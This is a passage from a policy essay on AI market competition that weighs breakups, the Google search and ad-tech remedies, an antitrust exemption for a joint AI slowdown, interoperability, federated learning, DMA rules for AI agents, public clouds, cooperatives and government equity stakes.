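Hovenkamp prefers injunctions against particular illegal practices to breaking up a platform, and he offers two other alternatives. One is to require interoperability or the pooling of valuable information. The other is to restructure a platform's management without splitting up its assets. For example, merchants who compete on a shopping site might share control of its rules. The law would then treat their decisions as agreements among competitors, which plaintiffs can challenge more easily than one company's decisions. A cloud company's customers might similarly oversee how it allocates chips, but that would give rival AI developers a regular occasion to coordinate.

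### Court cases and advance rules

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that court cases come too late, after a company has entrenched itself. They also doubt that the independent developer in the cloud example would win. In *linkLine* (2009), AT&T's rivals complained that it charged them a high wholesale price for internet lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them. The developer might instead accuse the cloud company of predatory pricing, but it would have to prove that the company sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later. The company probably isn't selling below cost, since it charges $110 for something that costs $80.

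Their warning against waiting draws on the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that governments know least about a technology when it is easiest to regulate. They think the AI industry's structure is stable enough for rules now, even though its products keep changing.

AEI agrees that technology moves faster than lawsuits but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that markets often change before a case ends, so an order may target a market position that is already weakening. The Trump administration expressed a similar view in March 2026, when the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) that America had at least five frontier AI laboratories and that concentration didn't seem to be a problem.

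Advance rules can fail too. The International Center for Law & Economics cites research on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. When Google changed how it displays its maps to comply, people had to make 21 percent more map searches, but competing map services gained no traffic. This is a reason to test a rule before applying it widely, and it weakens the claim that regulators can easily foresee which rules will help competitors. But Narechania and Sitaraman have the stronger argument about the cloud, because existing doctrine would leave the developer with almost no case, no matter how quickly the courts worked.

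### The Google remedies

Two American cases against Google show what judges do after the government proves a violation. In the first, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop making such payments.

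In September 2025 he refused to do either. He prohibited exclusive contracts and made Google share some of its search data and results with qualified competitors. AI was central to his reasoning. He wrote that chatbots threatened Google in a way no ordinary search engine had, and that investors were spending heavily on them, so he was reluctant to restructure a market that was already changing. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, to stop Google from using them to win chatbot users as it had used them to protect its search engine.

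The second case concerned the software that websites use to sell advertising space. Publishers used Google's ad server, DFP, to manage their space and its exchange, AdX, to auction it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied DFP and AdX together. The Justice Department and 17 states sought the sale of both products (Montoya 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*).

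Brinkema refused to order a breakup in September 2026, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" (Gallaher, 2026, *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation*). Google may no longer require publishers that use DFP to use AdX as well, and it must connect both to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers take bids from several exchanges. Brinkema also declined to make Google publish the code that runs DFP's auctions (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*).

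Google and the government both appealed in the search case in early 2026, and the Open Markets Institute has filed a brief urging the appeals court to do more to restore competition. In the advertising case, Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported in September that the Justice Department had praised the order without ruling out an appeal.

Barry Lynn, the institute's executive director, calls the refusals "cowardice". He tells Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that the judges failed to follow their own findings, but he still counts the cases as huge victories because years of litigation kept Google from making other disruptive acquisitions. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer now at Princeton, puts more of the blame on the government. He says it brought too little engineering expertise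 to answer Google's argument that separating its systems would be next to impossible, and notes that Google also advertises how good Gemini is at rewriting software. Lynn agrees that the Justice Department explained the breakup badly.

Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) defends the advertising ruling by arguing that nobody should punish a company for building the best product. That defense isn't enough, because both judges found that Google had also broken the law. A better one builds on a concession by the institute's legal director, Vaheesan (2026), who accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google originally won the search market with a superior product. If most people would choose Google anyway, the illegal contracts explain only part of its share, and losing Chrome could reduce that share by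 more than the contracts raised it. Even so, some mainstream economists think Mehta was too cautious. Steve Salop, writing for ProMarket, doubts that the order will open search to competition and suggests ways to strengthen it.

This defense is weaker in the advertising case, where Google's violation was tying together two of its own products. Selling one of them would have addressed the violation directly. Brinkema's refusal to order a sale depends more on whether one was practical, and Kshirsagar says the government failed to contest that point properly.

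If judges won't separate a company's businesses after finding that it illegally tied them together, they are very unlikely to separate cloud businesses from AI model businesses when nobody has proved a violation. Advocates of separation would therefore need Congress to act. Gallaher supports the AMERICA Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the largest advertising companies from owning several parts of the advertising system.

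### An exemption for slowing AI down

In 2026, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

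The Open Markets Institute objects to the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They want AI companies to work through a standards body that represents a broad range of interests and answers to the government. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could protect today's leading companies from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also questioned the companies' sincerity.

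Supporters of an antitrust exemption point to the race between laboratories, in which each may prefer that everyone slow down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Lawfare argues that even the possibility of an antitrust investigation can keep cautious companies from cooperating, and suggests copying an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint safety tests and shared resources as well as shared information.

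Companies can probably do much of that already. The antitrust lawyer Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room than the dispute suggests. Agreeing to delay new models is riskier, because it limits what competitors sell. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

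The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help with shared safety tests. It would be less reassuring to companies planning a joint slowdown, because states and private parties could still sue, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

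That is the best argument for a narrow exemption, and Hanley and Rao's standards body doesn't fully answer it. If competing companies on the body set the pace of AI development, they are still making an agreement, even with an official present. If Congress or a regulator with authority from Congress set the pace, the companies would be obeying the law and would need no exemption, but the government would have to decide how fast AI should advance.

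## Interoperability and public options

A customer's threat to leave a dominant company is credible only if leaving isn't too difficult. In the early twentieth century, many American cities had two unconnected telephone networks. If one had 9,000 subscribers and the other 1,000, nearly every new customer would choose the larger one because it reached nine times as many people. Rules requiring the companies to connect their networks let customers of either one call all 10,000 subscribers, so the smaller company could compete on price and service.

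Interoperability means that competing systems can work together. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed a related rule, number portability, which required local telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a competitor. Customers who switched didn't have to give everyone they knew a new number. Interoperability and number portability made it easier to leave a telephone company, but they didn't lower the cost of building a network.

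### Switching clouds and models

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similar rules for AI. Each cloud company offers its own specialized tools, and a developer that builds on them has to rewrite software to switch clouds. If switching costs $3 million, the current provider can charge up to $3 million more than a rival over the life of a contract without losing the business. Compatible tools would shrink that margin and let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another. But the developer would still choose mainly among Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a new cloud of their size would be no cheaper to build.

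A common API would make it easier to switch models. Today a company that wants to replace an OpenAI model with a Google one may have to rewrite the code that sends its requests. The industry has partly solved this problem without a mandate, because many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format. Copyright might have prevented such copying, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court held that Google had made fair use of code from the Java API when it built Android.

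Two models can answer the same request differently even if they share a common API. An insurer that uses one model to read claims would have to test a replacement on its own claims before trusting it. A common API also would not lower the cost of training a competitive model, and a provider could still turn a customer away unless a nondiscrimination rule prevented it.

### Federated learning

Narechania and Sitaraman's most ambitious interoperability proposal is federated learning, which lets several companies train one model without sharing their data. Each company receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A coordinator combines those changes into an improved model and sends it to every company. If regulators required competitors to train this way, the data from one application's users would also benefit its competitors.

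Federated learning would help most where several companies each hold a little of the relevant data. For example, suppliers of diagnostic software could learn from one another's rare cases without merging their patient records. It would help less with general-purpose chatbots if, as Goldstein and Salib argue, their developers no longer depend much on user data. It also would not lower the cost of computing power, and it would make competing products more alike.

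### AI agents and European law

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel, raise the same problem for consumers. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) makes the institute's case that a company whose agent handled most of a person's purchases could charge sellers high commissions, favor advertisers, or use what it knew about the person to set the highest price they would pay. Colville thinks these abuses are less likely where users can easily change agents.

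Switching AI agents may be hard, because the largest companies connect their agents to products people already use. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Switching would be as easy as changing telephone companies only if people could take with them what the old agent had learned about them, and the new agent had the same access to their phones and apps.

Even if switching were easy, users wouldn't know to leave an agent that secretly took commissions. An earlier Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, addresses this problem more directly. Hubbard argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't.

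The French competition authority's study of the sector, *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), warned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84 percent of it, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). That is very concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers without a major phone operating system, so they aren't the "same gatekeepers" of the institute's title. They would benefit from rules that opened Google's and Apple's phones to outside agents.

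The European Union already has such a rule in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, find the law surprisingly well suited to AI agents in the near term. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let users uninstall its agent unless the agent is essential. It must also give outside agents the same access to hardware and software features that its own agent has.

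Other scholars are less confident. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts that the DMA covers many agents. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that the law may soon be outdated because legislators didn't have AI in mind. Göhsl's doubt matters more for restraining a powerful agent than for protecting a new one, because the duty to open a phone to outside agents falls on the company that controls the operating system, whether or not the law covers the agents.

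The DMA has done less about the cloud. It lists cloud computing among the services it can regulate, but Manganelli (2026) observes in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* that the Commission had designated none of the largest cloud companies. Manganelli thinks the law's tests suit platforms that connect two groups, such as buyers and sellers, but fit poorly with businesses that supply computing power. Another EU law, the Data Act, has required cloud companies since September 2025 to remove contractual and technical obstacles to switching providers. As adopted, it also bans switching charges from January 12, 2027.

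### Objections to forced sharing

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had mishandled rivals' orders for access to its network to discourage customers from choosing those rivals. The Court warned that forcing companies to share the source of their advantage may weaken both the monopolist's incentive to invest and rivals' incentive to build their own facilities. It also thought judges were poorly suited to set the terms of sharing.

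Suppose a company could spend $10 million on data to improve its model, and the improvement would bring in $15 million if no rival had it. If federated learning gave four rivals the same improvement, competition might reduce that return to $3 million, and the company wouldn't buy the data.

*Trinko* limits what judges can order under antitrust law. Verizon already had a duty to share under the Telecommunications Act, and the Court treated that regulation as a reason not to intervene under antitrust law. Narechania and Sitaraman want similar rules from legislatures and agencies, so the decision doesn't block them. But a badly designed statute can discourage investment as easily as a court order can. That risk is serious for federated learning but much smaller for cloud switching, because a cloud company keeps its data centers even if its customers can leave. Even Hovenkamp, who opposes breaking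 up the large platforms, sometimes favors interoperability.

Mandatory sharing is also pointless if companies can already get the data they need, as Alden Abbott and Satya Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* Developers can collect data from the web, license it or buy it from brokers. Data owners have good reason to sell to many customers, because selling data once doesn't use it up. Abbott and Marar point out that OpenAI had a commanding lead in September 2023, yet by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4. They consider data an ordinary cost of doing business, and would call it a barrier to entry only if it hurt consumers more than the proposed intervention would.

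Their evidence is good for chatbots but weaker for specialized products. They say the right kind of data matters more than the amount. If so, a company with exclusive access to a hospital system's records has a considerable advantage over rivals who can buy only general data. Their argument also gives no reason to oppose easier cloud switching or a common API, because neither requires companies to share training data.

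Privacy and security are harder problems. Federated learning keeps records where they are, but researchers have reconstructed some training data from the parameter changes that participants send back. A participant could also corrupt the shared model by sending harmful changes. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that any such rule would have to address personal information, which is difficult to anonymize reliably. Opening phones to outside agents also carries risks. In 2024 Apple withheld several features from the EU, saying that the DMA's interoperability requirements could force it to compromise users' privacy and security.

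Number portability created a security problem too. Criminals learned to move a victim's number to their own phone and intercept the codes that banks send by text message. The Federal Communications Commission kept portability but adopted rules in 2023 that require mobile companies to check a customer's identity more securely before moving a number. Similar checks could protect people who change agents, but they would need to be stricter, because someone who stole an agent's permissions might get into the victim's email and bank account at once.

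### Public cloud computing

Interoperability makes it easier for customers to switch providers, but they also need a better provider to switch to. A public option, usually offered at a price the government sets, gives private competitors a reason to keep their prices down and their quality up, and competition should also keep the public service efficient. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's garbage collection became more efficient after private collectors began competing with it.

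In the earlier example, a cloud company charged $100 for computing power that cost it $60. A public cloud charging $75 could force the company to cut its price, but only if the public cloud had room for the customers who wanted to leave. If it could serve just 1 percent of them, it would soon fill up, and the company could keep charging everyone else $100. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a public cloud would increase competition only marginally. They also value it as a source of affordable computing for researchers and as a backup if a private supplier fails.

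Building a public cloud at a useful scale is expensive. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that the US Department of Energy planned nine supercomputers with technology companies. The largest of the AI machines, designed with Oracle, would have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the H100's price, that many chips would cost about $4 billion, less than 3 percent of what customers worldwide now spend on cloud services each quarter. A public cloud would also have to pay Nvidia's prices unless it found another source of chips.

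The National AI Research Resource is a more modest plan to give American researchers computing power and data. A federal task force proposed it in detail in 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Narechania and Sitaraman complain that the plan did not specify how much computing power the government would own and how much it would rent from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

If the government rents computing power at $100 and offers it to researchers at $70, taxpayers cover the other $30 and the cloud company still collects $100. The market gains no new supplier, and researchers build their work on the dominant company's tools. Renting does let researchers start immediately, and the government doesn't end up owning outdated chips. It is a reasonable way to subsidize research, but it puts almost no competitive pressure on the cloud companies.

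The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024, using computing power and other help from federal agencies and from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a longer-term operations center, offering up to $35 million over five years. The resource was still a pilot at the start of 2026, and the planned center would mainly coordinate access to computing power rather than supply a new public cloud.

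### What public money could add

Goldstein and Salib list public options among the antimonopoly proposals for AI and recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". If investors and cheap open models already hold prices down as much as Goldstein and Salib think, a publicly funded model would do little to lower them further. The OECD also finds that model prices have fallen and that developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, but it still sees structural risks to competition elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave cloud computing and chips out of their analysis, so their argument is much weaker against a public cloud.

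Public money can also pay for work that customers won't fund. A university that wants to test whether a medical model fails for a small group of patients may have no product to sell. Publicly funded datasets that include enough of those patients would help every supplier and address a problem that competition between hospital software companies could make worse.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support publicly owned models because they think the government could align them with democratic values instead of corporate profits. But a government that ran a popular chatbot could use it to promote itself, so the chatbot's managers would need independence from elected officials. Private competitors would also provide some protection, which is a reason to prefer a public option to nationalizing the leading companies.

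Europe's experience suggests that public funding alone won't reduce dependence on dominant companies. The EU is helping to pay for large computing centers and for groups of companies that build models. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) argues that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to American laboratories and cloud companies. If a subsidized European developer runs its product on Amazon's cloud, for example, Amazon earns more as the developer grows.

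### Cooperatives

A cooperative belongs to the people or businesses that use it. Land O'Lakes and Ace Hardware are American examples. If AI developers jointly owned the cloud company in the earlier example, its $40 profit would go back to them, so they would gain nothing by overcharging themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and the government. They also imagine a model whose users govern it, or one that gives people a stake in return for contributing data.

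Cooperatives can restrain a monopoly without a regulator to set its prices, which would suit an industry where costs change fast. Their main difficulty is money, because universities and small developers can't raise billions of dollars the way Google can. American farmers faced a similar problem in the 1930s, and the federal government lent their cooperatives the money to build electric lines. But the farmers all wanted much the same thing, while a cloud cooperative's members would compete for the newest chips and disagree about when to replace them. A cooperative would therefore probably work better for academic research than for the whole industry.

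### Government equity stakes

A government equity stake makes the public part owner of an existing company, without creating a competitor or giving users control. In 2025 the Trump administration converted a grant to the chipmaker Intel into a 10 percent stake. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the federal government now owns shares.

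Proposals for government equity stakes now extend to AI developers. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both interested in the idea. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, which opposes it, says that OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of its shares and that Sanders wants the public to own 50 percent of the top AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) says Sanders's plan would create a $7 trillion fund.

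Supporters of public ownership want the public to share in AI's profits and to have a say in how the companies use their power. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, note that governments own shares in Volkswagen and Renault, and argue that such holdings can keep jobs at home. They criticize the Trump administration for buying stakes with almost no public debate, but they don't think that discredits public ownership. They put the value of the Intel stake at five times what the government paid, which makes it a good investment so far.

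The Open Markets Institute wants more public control over AI but rejects government equity stakes in AI companies. Its *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) called such stakes "fundamentally unworkable" in November. A year earlier, *The Corner Newsletter* (2025) described Trump's wider strategy of buying stakes as "geared to fail".

Free-market critics agree with that conclusion. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that government stakes would make it harder to distinguish regulators from market participants. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* objects that the government would become part owner of companies that influence what Americans read and believe.

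Some of these problems depend on the kind of stake. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Nonvoting shares held by an independent fund could pay the public without letting officials direct a chatbot, but they would give the public no say in how the company behaves. Voting shares would provide that say, but officials could abuse it.

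Neither kind removes the conflict of interest that should worry antimonopoly advocates most. A government that owned half of a dominant AI company would receive half of any extra profit from overcharging customers, and would lose money on its shares if its own antitrust lawyers made the market more competitive.
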